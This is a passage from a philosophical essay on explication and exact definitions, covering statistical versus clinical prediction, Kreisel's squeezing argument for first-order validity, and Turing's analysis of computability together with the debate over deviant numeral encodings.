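Dutilh Novaes and Reck's explanation is that a mechanical rule shuts out irrelevant influences on judgement. A doctor who has just diagnosed a disease is more likely to diagnose it again in another patient the same day, because it comes to mind more easily. Doctors also tend to look for evidence that supports their diagnosis and neglect evidence against it. People are inconsistent too, whereas a formula always gives the same answer for the same data. Radiologists who see the same chest X-ray on different days contradict their own verdict of "normal" or "abnormal" about 20 per cent of the time.

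This fits the broader view of formal methods as cognitive tools that Dutilh Novaes developed in *Formal Languages in Logic* (2012). Someone who manipulates symbols by rule can temporarily set aside what the symbols mean, along with many beliefs and habits that would otherwise influence the reasoning. On this view, a formalism changes how people reason as well as saving effort. Exactness is useful here because it makes the mechanical procedure possible.

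One study that Meehl described supports the explanation well, because its judges could recognize the relevant factors but could not combine them into valid predictions. Skilled judges read interviews with caseworkers' clients and rated the clients on several factors. A crude formula that combined these ratings predicted the clients' later progress, with a correlation of 0.62 in the original cases and 0.52 in 47 new ones. The judges' own predictions from the same interviews had no validity and did not agree with one another.

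The method of combining information can be simple. Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that formulas can outperform intuition even when nobody has calculated the best weights. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 factors favoured a prisoner's success on parole. By Meehl's figures, two prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success, but the count was clearly better at predicting failure.

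Recht offers an explanation that does not depend on biases. Suppose forecasters give each prisoner a probability p of reoffending, and their penalty is the squared distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the prisoner reoffends and 0 otherwise. Take a group of prisoners with identical records, of whom a fraction q reoffend. A forecaster who gives them all the same p has an average penalty of

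q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the penalty is lowest when p = q. If 30 per cent of the group reoffend, the best forecast for each member is 0.3. When the future resembles the past, a table of past frequencies gives roughly this answer. So once everyone agrees on the data, the possible outcomes and scoring by averages, statistics wins almost by definition. Recht calls this "metrical determinism".

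He assumes that the forecaster and the formula have the same data. The counsellors in the grades study had more data, and they could have ignored the interviews and predicted from the two scores alone. Most of them did worse than the formula, which suggests that they used the information badly, as Dutilh Novaes and Reck would expect.

A person can also improve on a statistical table by knowing something it leaves out. In Meehl's best-known example, a table shows that a certain professor goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. A person who knows this will rightly overrule the table. Meehl agreed but said that one should still count how often people are right when they claim to have spotted such an exception. He also thought that clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions, where nobody can list the possible answers in advance.

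### When no later outcome decides

Dutilh Novaes and Reck see an analogy between explication and the wine case, though they do not claim that prediction rules are explications and concede that the rules' main purpose is not to form concepts. In their analogy, the informal idea that the best vintages follow a wet spring and a warm, dry summer corresponds to the explicandum, and Ashenfelter's formula corresponds to the explicatum. But the informal idea is a belief about what causes good wine, not a concept of good wine. The formula improves that belief, but it simply replaces the concept with a high price. Its forecasts, however accurate, cannot show that price is a good measure of quality.

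The grades case is simpler because the concept does not change. The counsellors and the formula both predicted a student's average, by different methods, and the university's records at the end of the year showed which predictions were closer. The formula's success is evidence that departing from expert *judgement* can be an improvement, but not that departing from a *concept* is, because the formula succeeded by coming closer to an outcome that both sides had accepted as the standard.

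The Goldberg rule lies somewhere in between. No blood test shows whether a patient is neurotic or psychotic, so researchers score the rule against a diagnosis, which is itself a clinical judgement. A success rate of 70 per cent measures how often the rule agrees with that diagnosis, not whether the distinction between neurosis and psychosis is a good one. Even a perfect success rate could not have settled whether the American Psychiatric Association should stop using neurosis as a class of diagnosis, as it did in 1980.

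Many concepts have no later outcome against which to check a definition. Suppose a logician proposes that an argument is valid only if it has at most two premises. The rule is exact, and anyone can apply it without being influenced by mood or context, but it is plainly wrong. People know this from their judgements about particular arguments. But if those judgements are the only standard, every departure from them counts as an error, and no one can show that a definition has improved on them. The grade formula would have faced the same problem if researchers had scored it against the counsellors' opinions instead of the grades.

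Still, part of the psychological evidence carries over. A radiologist who gives opposite verdicts on the same X-ray has made a mistake, and we can tell this without knowing what is wrong with the patient. Similarly, if people's judgements about whether a concept applies change with the wording of the question or the order of the examples, a definition loses little credibility by conflicting with those judgements. A conflict with stable judgements is more serious.

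Zoologists had no later outcome to wait for either, but besides using judgements about what counts as a fish, they could examine the animals and find out which general statements were true of them. From this they could learn how useful Piscis was for zoology without deciding whether whales had ever really been fish.

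## Logical validity and the squeezing argument

In 1967 the logician Georg Kreisel gave what looks like a proof that the standard definition of validity covers exactly the right arguments, at least in first-order logic. A logician can't check such a definition by waiting for a later outcome or by examining a physical thing such as an animal. If Kreisel was right, people can sometimes show that a definition fits, rather than just fail to find a case where it doesn't.

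The informal concept is that of an argument valid in virtue of its form. Here is a short example:

There is someone whom everyone trusts. So everyone trusts someone.

The argument from "there is someone whom everyone trusts" to "everyone trusts someone" is valid because the premise cannot be true and the conclusion false, whatever the people are like. It works equally well with "admires" or "owes money to" in place of "trusts", since its validity depends only on how "everyone" and "someone" are arranged. The reverse argument is not valid, because each person might trust only themselves.

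### Two exact definitions

First-order logic has variables for individual things but not for properties or sets of them. In the example, Txy means that x trusts y, ∀x means "for every x", and ∃y means "for some y". The premise is ∃y∀x Txy, and the conclusion is ∀x∃y Txy.

One exact definition of validity is derivability. A proof system is a list of rules that allow certain steps from sentence to sentence because of their shape alone, and an argument is derivable if finitely many such steps lead from its premises to its conclusion. For the example, they are roughly these:

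1. Someone is such that everyone trusts them. Call this person a.
2. Take any person b. Everyone trusts a, so b trusts a.
3. So b trusts someone.
4. We assumed nothing special about b, so everyone trusts someone.

The other definition uses models. A model consists of a set of things, called the domain, and an interpretation that fixes what each name stands for and what each predicate applies to. A countermodel to an argument is a model in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. An argument is valid in the model-theoretic sense if it has no countermodel. The reverse argument has a countermodel in which the domain is the natural numbers and Txy means that x is less than y. Every number is less than some number, but no number is greater than every number. Logicians usually credit this definition to Tarski, who published an account of logical consequence in 1936. Dean and Kurokawa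 (2021), in *On the methodology of informal rigour*, note that the precise modern version seems to have first appeared in print only in 1956.

Neither definition obviously fits the informal concept. The proof system may be missing a rule. The model-theoretic definition covers only domains that are sets, and in standard set theory some collections, including the collection of all sets, are too large to be sets. So an argument about the whole universe of sets might have true premises and a false conclusion even though it has no countermodel. Set theorists use first-order logic to reason about this universe, so they have a practical reason to rule out this possibility.

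### Kreisel's argument

Kreisel presented his argument in *Informal Rigour and Completeness Proofs*, which grew out of a lecture he gave in London in 1965. He took informal validity to mean truth in all structures, whether or not they are sets. He was discussing single sentences, but the reasoning is the same for arguments with premises:

1. Every derivable argument is informally valid.
2. No informally valid argument has a countermodel.
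3. Every argument without a countermodel is derivable.
4. So the derivable arguments, the informally valid arguments and the arguments without a countermodel are the same arguments.

One can support the claim that derivable arguments are valid by checking the rules one at a time. For example, if everyone trusts a, then b trusts a, no matter how large the structure is. If each step in a chain preserves truth, so does the whole chain. Kreisel pointed out that when Frege formulated his rules, logicians had forgotten the mathematician Bernard Bolzano's earlier set-theoretic definition of consequence, and Tarski had not yet rediscovered it. Logicians still recognized the rules as valid, so they must have been judging them by an informal concept.

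The claim that valid arguments have no countermodel is even simpler. A model is one kind of structure, so a countermodel is a structure in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

The remaining premise is Gödel's completeness theorem of 1929. Gödel proved that a set of first-order sentences has a model if no contradiction is derivable from it. Suppose a conclusion is not derivable from certain premises. Then no contradiction is derivable from those premises together with the denial of the conclusion, so there is a model in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. This model is a countermodel.

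This settles the worry about the universe of sets. If an argument has no countermodel, it has a derivation, and every step of the derivation preserves truth in all structures, including those too large to be sets.

The philosopher Hartry Field later named this a squeezing argument. *Squeezing arguments* (Smith, 2010) sets out the general form, which starts with an informal concept I, an exact concept S that is clearly sufficient for I, and an exact concept N that is clearly necessary for I. Everything that is S is then I, and everything that is I is N. Such an S and N are easy to find. For example, every man over seven feet is tall and every tall man is over five feet, but "tall" remains vague because many men are in between. If it can also be proved that everything that is N is S, nothing is in between, so all three concepts have the same extension.

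Smith's own version requires a weaker assumption about validity. The proof of the completeness theorem provides a countermodel whose members are all natural numbers, so N can be the property of having no countermodel of this kind. Then one only has to agree that an argument is invalid if it can lead from truth to falsehood about numbers. People who disagree about which very large sets exist can all accept this. The completeness theorem also needs little set theory. Dean and Kurokawa note that, given some weak axioms, it is equivalent to the principle that an infinite tree has an infinite path if it never splits into more than two branches at once.

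Only the completeness theorem is mathematics in the ordinary sense. The other two premises are claims about the informal concept of validity. Dean and Kurokawa think Kreisel would have considered it futile to seek a mathematical proof of them, because anyone checking the proof would have to rely on informal validity. Textbooks prove a "soundness theorem", but it states that derivable arguments have no countermodel and is not about the informal concept.

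For the same reason, the argument cannot persuade anyone who doubts classical logic to accept it. Intuitionists, for example, do not accept "A or not A" for every statement A, so they will deny that everything derivable in a classical system is valid. The logician Stephen Read pointed out that people with such doubts can give a parallel argument for their own proof system if they have a completeness theorem for it.

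### What logicians gained

If one accepts Kreisel's premises, first-order validity is a second counterexample, more important than odd numbers, to the claim that a definition can offer something new only by failing to match the concept. The formal definitions have the same extension as the informal concept, but they have consequences that were not visible in it. A computer can list all the derivations from given premises, starting with the shortest. If an argument is valid, a derivation of its conclusion will eventually appear on the list, although the search may go on forever if the argument is invalid. It is not obvious from the idea of truth in all structures that such a search exists, since no one could survey them all.

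The compactness theorem, which logicians use to show that Peano arithmetic has unintended models, follows too. If a set of sentences has no model, a contradiction is derivable from it. The derivation uses only finitely many of the sentences, so those sentences have no model either.

### Why it fails for second-order logic

Second-order logic also has variables for properties or sets, so one can state the principle of induction in a single sentence, which says that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. On the standard reading, these variables range over all subsets of the domain. The second-order axioms of arithmetic then have no unintended models, because every model is a copy of the number sequence. Whatever is true of the numbers is therefore true in every model, which makes it a valid consequence of the axioms.

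If every valid consequence of the axioms were derivable, every truth of arithmetic would be provable from them. Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules this out for any consistent system whose proofs a machine can check. Some second-order arguments therefore have neither a countermodel nor a derivation. Derivable arguments are still plausibly valid, and valid arguments plausibly have no countermodel, but the two bounds do not coincide.

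In 1950 the logician Leon Henkin recovered a completeness theorem by admitting more models. In a Henkin model, "any property" may cover only some subsets of the domain, as long as these include every subset that a formula can define. Every argument without a Henkin countermodel is derivable. But some valid arguments may well have Henkin countermodels, because a model that leaves out some properties is not a fair counterexample if "any property" really means any property.

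Juliette Kennedy and Jouko Väänänen argue that we should accept the claim anyway, because nobody can tell the two kinds of model apart informally. Dean and Kurokawa are sympathetic but think Kreisel could not have agreed, because he relied on the standard reading when he argued that the continuum hypothesis has a definite answer. (The hypothesis is that no set of real numbers is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of all real numbers.) Kreisel admitted that he had no convincing proof for higher-order logic, "although one would expect one".

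### Etchemendy's objection

John Etchemendy attacked the model-theoretic definition in *The Concept of Logical Consequence* (1990). In a valid argument, he thought, something must guarantee that true premises lead to a true conclusion, and the mere absence of a countermodel is no such guarantee. One of his examples concerns a universe with only finitely many things in it, where every model would be finite. The following argument would then have no countermodel:

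Nothing is R to itself. If x is R to y and y is R to z, then x is R to z. So something is not R to anything.

If we start with any thing in a finite domain and keep moving to something that the current thing is R to, we eventually have to stop, because the premises prevent us from returning to a thing we have passed. So the conclusion is true in any finite domain where the premises are true. The natural numbers are a countermodel if R means "less than", but they are infinite. The definition therefore classifies this argument correctly only because there are enough things, and it is hard to see why the number of things in the universe should affect what follows from what.

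Etchemendy also gave examples where he thought the definition might have the wrong extension. In second-order logic, on the standard reading, either the continuum hypothesis or its negation comes out as a logical truth, though both look like substantial claims about sets. The definition might also miss valid arguments. Suppose 0 has some property, and so do 1, 2, and so on. It seems to follow that every natural number has it, but unintended models of arithmetic can serve as countermodels, because their extra elements may lack the property.

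He accepted that Kreisel's argument rules out errors of the first kind in first-order logic. Dean and Kurokawa suggest that the completeness theorem also partly provides the guarantee he wanted. If a first-order argument has no countermodel, it has a derivation, and a person who knows the premises can follow the derivation and come to know the conclusion. But the theorem holds only if there are infinitely many things, so the dependence on the size of the universe remains.

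Dutilh Novaes and Reck, following the philosopher Stewart Shapiro, reply that Etchemendy appeals to an "intuitive notion" of consequence without saying what it is. He skipped the clarification that Carnap wanted before any explication, and they think this held back the later debate. The argument about numbers, for example, is valid if "0", "1" and "number" have to keep their usual meanings, but invalid if we may reinterpret them. Until someone says which is intended, we can't tell whether the definition has missed a valid argument.

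The reply is weaker against the complaint about guarantees. In 2008 Etchemendy described an argument form whose instances all preserve truth, though we can find this out only by checking them one by one. He said that such arguments are not valid, because nobody could learn the conclusion from the premises. This partly clarifies the concept he had in mind.

### What gets squeezed

Field described Kreisel's argument as one about the intuitive notion of validity. Smith objects that there is no such notion, or at least none definite enough to squeeze. Beginners in logic are unsure about arguments like these:

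- It is raining and it is not raining, so the moon is made of cheese. This is derivable in classical logic, where anything follows from a contradiction. But the premise has nothing to do with the conclusion.
- The cup contains water, so it contains H₂O. If water is necessarily H₂O, the premise cannot be true without the conclusion. But the argument has a countermodel, because we can reinterpret "H₂O" to mean gold.

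Each of these examples challenges a different premise of Kreisel's argument. Anyone who rejects the argument about the moon has to deny that every derivable argument is valid, and anyone who accepts the argument about the cup has to accept that some valid arguments have countermodels. So one has to decide both cases before using the squeezing argument.

Smith therefore distinguishes three levels. We start with a jumble of ideas about what follows from what. We can refine these into the informal concept of validity in virtue of form, on which an argument is valid if no structure makes its premises true and its conclusion false. The third level consists of the exact definitions. Kreisel's argument leads from the refined concept to the exact definitions, but no proof leads from the jumble to the refined concept. Relevance logicians, who require premises to bear on the conclusion, refine the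 same ideas differently. Surprisingly little refinement is enough. We don't have to specify how large a structure can be or which sets exist, because the answers make no difference to which first-order arguments are valid.

Kreisel might have accepted much of this. According to Dean and Kurokawa, he was interested in the concept that mathematicians had used since at least the mid-nineteenth century, not in everyday talk. Mathematicians had by then agreed on many of the questions that trouble beginners. But Kreisel resisted the idea that the concept had been vague until logicians defined it.

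The refined concept need not be unique either. Bezerra and Venturi (2021), in *Squeezing arguments and the plurality of informal notions*, argue that squeezing arguments fail to pick out a single informal notion of validity. Any concept that satisfies the two bounding claims has the same extension, whatever it means. So if one person thinks of validity as truth in all structures and another as truth under every replacement of the non-logical words, the argument cannot show which of them understands validity correctly.

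### A test on Aristotle's logic

The exact side of the argument can have the same problem. *Validity, the Squeezing Argument and Alternative Semantic Systems* (Andrade-Lotero and Dutilh Novaes, 2010) examines John Corcoran's modern reconstruction of Aristotle's syllogistic, for which logicians have proposed several kinds of model. Corcoran's proof system is sound and complete for each kind, meaning that an argument is derivable exactly when it has no countermodel of that kind. Andrade-Lotero and Dutilh Novaes proved that the kinds are nevertheless not equivalent, so a completeness theorem does not determine what the models should be.

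Very different interpretations can make the same syllogisms valid. In one that Leibniz devised in 1679, each term stands for a pair of positive whole numbers with no common factor above 1. "Every A is a B" is true if A's first number is divisible by B's first and A's second by B's second. "Some A is a B" is true if A's first number has no common factor above 1 with B's second, and A's second has none with B's first. "Some A is not a B" and "no A is a B" are the negations of these, respectively. The valid syllogisms are exactly those that are valid when the terms stand for non-empty sets. For instance, "every A is a B, every B is a C, so every A is a C" is valid because a number divisible by a second number is also divisible by everything that divides the second.

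But divisibility has nothing to do with what we mean when we say that every Greek is mortal. If someone used Leibniz's pairs in a squeezing argument, the completeness theorem would still hold, but we would have no immediate reason to believe that a valid argument cannot have a countermodel among the pairs. To believe that, we need a reason to regard each countermodel as a real case in which the premises are true and the conclusion false. In Smith's version this is easy, because numbers are things and "less than" is a relation between them, so the sentences could be about them. Andrade-Lotero and Dutilh Novaes conclude that logicians need criteria for judging whether a system of models is adequate.

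### Proof or choice

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel suggested that Kreisel's informal reasoning about concepts was much like Carnap's clarification of the explicandum. Kreisel disagreed. He replied that Carnap spoke only of replacing a concept with an adequate one and did not accept the problem of finding the correct explicatum and proving it correct. Kreisel offered his examples as cases where such proofs had succeeded.

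Given Smith's three levels, Carnap and Kreisel each seem to have been right about a different step. Carnap's description fits the step from the jumble of ideas to validity in virtue of form, where logicians chose one refinement over others and could defend the choice only as satisfactory. Kreisel's fits the step from validity in virtue of form to the exact definitions, where it makes sense to ask whether the extension is right, and the question has an answer. A squeezing argument is possible only if people already agree on a sufficient condition and a necessary condition for the informal concept, and a theorem shows that the two coincide. "Tall" meets the first requirement but not the second, and an unrefined idea of validity does not even meet the first.

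## Effective calculability and Turing's analysis

A computer that lists derivations will eventually find one for any valid first-order argument, but it may search forever if the argument is invalid. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a method that would always determine, in finitely many steps, whether such an argument is valid. They called this the main problem of mathematical logic, and logicians still use its German name, the *Entscheidungsproblem* ("decision problem"). Hilbert and Ackermann expected someone to find such a method.

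The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for an effective method in logic: it consists of finitely many exact instructions, it produces the result in finitely many steps if nobody makes a mistake, a person can carry it out with only paper and pencil, at least in principle, and it takes no insight or ingenuity. A function is *effectively calculable* if some effective method gives its values. In the 1930s, governments and businesses employed thousands of human "computers" to do this kind of work, calculating by fixed rules.

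Logicians already had an effective method for propositional logic, which deals only with words such as "and", "or" and "not". One can write out every combination of true and false for the parts of a formula and check whether the whole always comes out true. Logicians could recognize this as a method without defining "method". But to show that *no* method works for first-order logic, one has to prove something about every possible method, including those nobody has thought of.

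Church (1936), in *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory*, gave an example of how much depends on the word "calculable". Suppose we want a function whose value at n is 2 if some positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ, and 1 if none do. Such a function certainly exists, so the problem is trivial unless we want one that a person can calculate. (Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s supplied an easy method: the value is 2 when n is 1 or 2, and otherwise 1.)

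### Church's definition

Alonzo Church, a logician at Princeton, proposed to define the effectively calculable functions of positive whole numbers as the *recursive* functions. A function is recursive in his sense if each of its values follows from a finite list of equations by simple substitutions. For example, if S(x) is the number after x, two equations define addition:

f(x, 1) = S(x)

f(x, S(y)) = S(f(x, y))

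To add 3 and 2, we write 2 as S(1), so f(3, 2) = S(f(3, 1)) = S(S(3)) = 5. Church could equally have used the functions definable in his λ-calculus, a notation for calculating by substituting expressions into one another, because he and his student Stephen Kleene had proved that both definitions give the same functions.

Every recursive function is effectively calculable, because a person can work through the consequences of its defining equations until the required value appears. For the converse, Church argued that an algorithm produces a series of expressions, each of which a person can calculate from the earlier ones. If every step is recursive, the function is recursive too. But he had no independent reason to think that every step must be recursive. He remarked in a footnote that without some such assumption it was hard to see how "algorithm" could have an exact meaning.

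According to *Step by Recursive Step* (2014), Church first formulated the proposal in terms of the λ-calculus in early 1934, but had switched to recursiveness by the time he announced it in April 1935. Church told Kleene in a letter that Gödel had rejected the λ-calculus version as "thoroughly unsatisfactory". The logician Emil Post regarded the proposal as a working hypothesis and objected that calling it a definition hid the need to keep testing it.

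### Turing's human computer

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, began with the person doing the calculation. He asked what processes someone can carry out in computing a number, and imagined a human computer writing symbols on squared paper, like the paper in a child's arithmetic book. Since the computer can always manage without the second dimension, Turing replaced the page with a tape one square high. He then argued for several limits on what the computer can do, and each limit became a feature of his machine:

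| Limit on the person | Turing's reason | Feature of the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many symbols | With infinitely many, some would look almost exactly alike | A finite alphabet |
| Finitely many states of mind | With infinitely many, the person would confuse some of them | A finite list of internal states |
| A bounded field of view | Nobody can take in a long row of symbols at a glance | It scans one square at a time |
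| Local changes | The simplest steps alter one symbol or shift attention a short way | It changes only the scanned square and moves one square left or right |

The person's state of mind and the symbols in view determine the next step, so a table of rules can describe the machine completely.

Turing illustrated the bounded field of view with two numbers, one written with fifteen 9s and the other with sixteen. To tell them apart, a person has to compare them a few digits at a time, perhaps ticking off the digits in pencil. He allowed the person to see several squares at once and to jump several squares along, as long as there was a fixed limit on how many they could see and how far they could jump. A machine that scans one square at a time can do the same work in more steps, so the size of these limits doesn't affect what can be computed.

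The vaguest item in Turing's analysis is the state of mind. Rescorla (2007), in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, finds the phrase ill-defined and asks why only finitely many such states should matter. Turing had offered an alternative that avoids it, in which the person takes a break after every step and leaves a note explaining how to continue. The written note replaces the state of mind.

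Turing's own first example was a machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately forever. An equally small machine can test whether a row of strokes has an even number of strokes in it. It starts at the left end in the state EVEN and follows four rules:

| State | Scanned square | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVEN | stroke | move right | ODD |
| ODD | stroke | move right | EVEN |
| EVEN | blank | print Y | stop |
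| ODD | blank | print N | stop |

Given three strokes, the machine passes through ODD, EVEN and ODD, reaches the blank square and prints N. A person could do the same with a row of a million strokes without counting them, because they would only need to remember whether the number so far was even or odd.

### What no machine can decide

Turing also designed a universal machine, which can simulate any other Turing machine if its tape begins with a description of that machine. The description serves as a program, and one can number all the programs 0, 1, 2 and so on.

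Using this numbering, let f(n) be 1 more than the output of program n when it starts with the number n on its tape, or 0 if it never stops with an output. No program computes f, because program n gives either the wrong value at n or no value. So f would be a counterexample to Turing's thesis if it were effectively calculable. A person could try to calculate f(n) by finding program n, running it on n and adding 1 to the result, but if the program is still running after a million steps, the person doesn't know whether to keep waiting or to write 0.

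Turing turned a similar argument about infinite sequences of digits into a proof. If a machine could determine which programs eventually stop, another machine could use its output to compute f. No machine computes f, so no machine can determine which programs stop. The problem of determining whether a program stops is called the *halting problem*, although Turing's version concerned whether a machine ever prints a given symbol.

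He then applied the result to logic. For each machine he wrote a first-order formula meaning roughly that if the machine works according to its table, a 0 appears on the tape at some point. He proved that the formula is derivable exactly when the machine prints a 0. A machine that could decide which formulas are derivable could therefore decide which machines print a 0, which is impossible. Church had reached the same conclusion about the Entscheidungsproblem a few months earlier, in *A Note on the Entscheidungsproblem*, using his own definition. For the 1938 edition of their textbook, Hilbert and Ackermann removed the sentence saying that they expected a solution.

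Turing's theorem is only about Turing machines. To conclude that no effective method solves the problem, one also needs the *Church–Turing thesis*, the claim that the effectively calculable functions are exactly those a Turing machine can compute.

### The grounds for the thesis

It is easy to see that whatever a Turing machine computes is effectively calculable, because a person can follow the machine's table of rules without any ingenuity. The controversial half of the thesis is the converse, that Turing machines can compute everything that is effectively calculable.

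One piece of evidence is that different definitions agree. While preparing his paper, Turing learned of Church's proposal and added an appendix outlining a proof that his machines and the λ-calculus are equivalent. Church had already taken the agreement between the λ-calculus and recursiveness as support for his definition. The agreement shows that the class of functions doesn't depend on the details of one notation, but the definitions might all leave out the same methods. The earlier agreement does not seem to have convinced Gödel, who apparently accepted the thesis only after seeing Turing's work. Turing considered a proof of equivalence useful when one definition is more convincing than the other, because it then supports the less convincing one too.

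The lack of a known counterexample also supports the thesis. Turing showed that his machines can compute the digits of π and e, of every real number that solves an algebraic equation with whole-number coefficients, and of several other large classes of numbers. In the nine decades since, no one has produced a function that people can calculate by rule and proved that no Turing machine computes it. The function f looked like a promising candidate, but its recipe requires an answer that no one knows how to calculate. This evidence is good but inductive, which would be more worrying if all the methods people had tried were similar.

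Turing's analysis of the human computer is stronger because it explains why there are no counterexamples. It also fills the gap in Church's argument, which assumed that each step of an algorithm is recursive. Turing argued from the limits on what people can see and remember that each step must be simple enough for a machine. Church acknowledged that Turing's definition made the connection with the ordinary notion "evident immediately", and Gödel went further, calling it "both correct and unique". Turing was more cautious, writing that any argument for the thesis must ultimately rest on intuition and is therefore rather unsatisfactory as mathematics. Later logicians have tried to improve on this by stating the limits he identified as axioms.

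### What the definition leaves out

Turing kept the limits on human sight and memory but dropped the limits on time, paper, patience and accuracy. Under his definition, a person can therefore test a propositional formula with 60 variables by truth table, even though this requires 2⁶⁰ rows and would take about 37 billion years at one row per second.

If the informal concept was what people can calculate in practice, the definition is far too broad. The result about the Entscheidungsproblem still holds, because if a person with endless time and paper who never makes a mistake cannot decide by following rules which arguments are valid, no one can. But the breadth matters a great deal to someone who wants to know which calculations are worth starting. Computer scientists who study that question use narrower definitions that limit the number of steps.

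The definition also deliberately excludes some things. Rescorla imagines a person with a mysterious faculty who knows the values of a function that no machine can compute. Turing's analysis doesn't rule out such a person, but it implies that they are not *computing* the values. The analysis also doesn't cover every conceivable device. The logician Robin Gandy, a former student of Turing's, pointed out that we can imagine a machine that prints any number of symbols at once, which no human could do.

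### A notation that "solves" the halting problem

Rescorla's main objection is that Turing machines work on strings of symbols, and a string stands for a number only in some notation. A machine that doubles a row of strokes computes 2n if n strokes stand for n. Some textbooks use n + 1 strokes for n, so that 0 has a visible numeral, and in that notation the same machine computes 2n + 1.

These two notations agree about which functions are computable, but others do not. Call a program *halting* if it eventually stops when it starts with its own number on the tape. List the numbers of the halting programs in increasing order, and do the same for the rest. Now let rows with an even number of strokes stand for the numbers on the first list, in order, and let rows with an odd number of strokes stand for the numbers on the second. Suppose, for instance, that the first three halting programs are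 2, 3 and 7, and that the first three others are 0, 1 and 4. The notation then begins like this:

| Number of strokes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number they stand for | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 4 |

In this notation, the four-rule machine that tests for evenness solves the halting problem. Given the numeral for any program, it prints Y if the program halts and N if it doesn't. A person who follows its rules stays within all of Turing's limits, because those limits apply to the marks on the paper and not to what the marks stand for.

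The same trick works for any yes-or-no question about numbers, provided that infinitely many numbers get each answer. Rescorla's example is whether Peano arithmetic proves the sentence assigned to a given number. *Deviant Encodings and the Turing Definition of Computability* (Copeland and Proudfoot, 2003) describes several ways to "solve" the halting problem by hiding the answer in the notation for the input or the output. *The Anti-Mechanist Argument Based on Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (Quinon, 2020) recounts a version of theirs in which an all-knowing programmer "winks" at the user by giving the halting programs numerals of a special form, such as even ones.

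Nobody could use such a notation, because writing down the question would require already having solved the problem. To ask the machine about program 7, a person has to write four strokes, and to know that four is the right number, they must already know that program 7 halts.

The obvious remedy is to allow only notations in which a person can calculate which number a numeral stands for. Rescorla, who accepts the Church–Turing thesis, uses this condition to repair the argument for it. Suppose someone can calculate a function f. Given a row of strokes, they can calculate which number it stands for, calculate the value of f for that number, and write the result in strokes. This procedure is an effective method for turning strings into strings, so by Turing's analysis a machine can carry it out.

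But the condition contains the concept that Turing was supposed to analyse, because it explains calculating one number from another in terms of calculating a number from a symbol. One could avoid this by choosing a single notation, such as plain strokes, and defining computability in terms of it. This definition has the right extension, but Rescorla objects that it doesn't say what all calculations with numbers have in common, since people have also calculated with Roman numerals, decimals and the Babylonians' base 60. So the definition seems to be either circular or tied to an arbitrary notation.

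### Replies to the charge of circularity

Requiring that a machine can compute the function in *every* notation is too strict, because it excludes even doubling. Stewart Shapiro proved that a function meets this requirement only if, on all but finitely many inputs, it always gives the same value or always returns the input unchanged.

One could instead accept a notation if a person can mechanically translate its numerals into strokes. This criterion involves only strings, so it avoids the circle, and it excludes the halting notation. But one could just as well require translation into the halting notation. We prefer strokes because we can read them, and Rescorla concludes that a notation is acceptable because it is readable.

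In 1982 Shapiro proposed a better test. A notation passes if a person can mechanically get from any numeral to the numeral for the next number. The halting notation fails this test. Its numeral for 0 is a particular row of strokes, and anyone who could mechanically find each next numeral could count up from there to the numeral for n, check whether its length is even, and so solve the halting problem. The test again concerns only strings, and it is a natural one because people use numerals to count.

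Rescorla admits that this comes much closer to a satisfying analysis, but objects that the test can fail when a number has more than one numeral. He constructs a notation in which a person can always find a numeral for the next number, but has no general method for telling which number a numeral stands for. This is a reason to deny that Shapiro's test captures what "calculable" *means*, but not to doubt which functions are calculable, because the test gives the right answer when each number has only one numeral, and Rescorla and Shapiro agree on what that answer is.

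Shapiro (2017), in *Computing with numbers and other non-syntactic things*, rejects the assumption behind the charge. He argues that people compute directly only with strings and compute with numbers by way of notation, so Turing had no separate concept of numerical calculation to analyse. Rescorla had already replied to an earlier version of this view. He argued that the multiplication method children learn gives the product of two numbers, and that using numerals does not mean calculating only numerals. Shapiro, Snyder and Samuels (2022), in *Computability, Notation, and de re Knowledge of Numbers*, take up a related remark by the philosopher Saul Kripke, who saw a close connection between computing something and knowing which thing it is. For example, Euclid's algorithm can tell a person which number is the greatest common divisor of two others. If the answer came out in the halting notation,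 the person would have a row of strokes and might not know which number it was.

Copeland and Proudfoot agreed in 2003 that a definition of computability needs some way to exclude deviant notations. They later defended Turing in *Deviant encodings and Turing's analysis of computability* (2010), discussing what they call Turing's Notational Thesis. Turing's own paper also provides material for a defence. His computing machines start with a blank tape, so nobody can hide an answer in the input, and they print the binary digits of a number in the ordinary order. To solve the halting problem in this setting, a machine would have to print a sequence in which each digit shows whether the corresponding program halts. The machine that prints 0101... forever does this only if someone reads the digits in a peculiar order, which Turing's fixed way of reading the output excludes. Rescorla can still answer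 that Turing fixed one notation without saying in general which notations are acceptable.

None of this threatens the original result about logic. The Entscheidungsproblem is about formulas, which are already strings, and Rescorla concedes that Turing may well have analyzed computing with strings correctly. A string of three strokes has a built-in connection with three strokes on paper that the number 3 does not have with any numeral. Quinon is less willing to exempt strings, because she thinks deviant encodings can arise whatever objects people take themselves to be computing with.

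### Is the thesis an explication?

Quinon doubts that any conceptual analysis can fully escape the circle. At some point, someone has to decide which interpretation they intend. She therefore suggests treating the Church–Turing thesis as a Carnapian explication and making this decision during the initial clarification. A person can explain that they mean calculation with numerals people know how to read, giving decimals and strokes as examples and the halting notation as an example of what they don't mean. This explanation uses the informal concept of calculation, which Carnap allowed because the clarification comes before the definition and isn't part of it.

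This also fits Carnap's warning that uninterpreted symbols do not apply to anything. Church's equations alone cannot determine which numbers the expressions 1, S(1) and S(S(1)) stand for, so he had to add that they stand for 1, 2 and 3.

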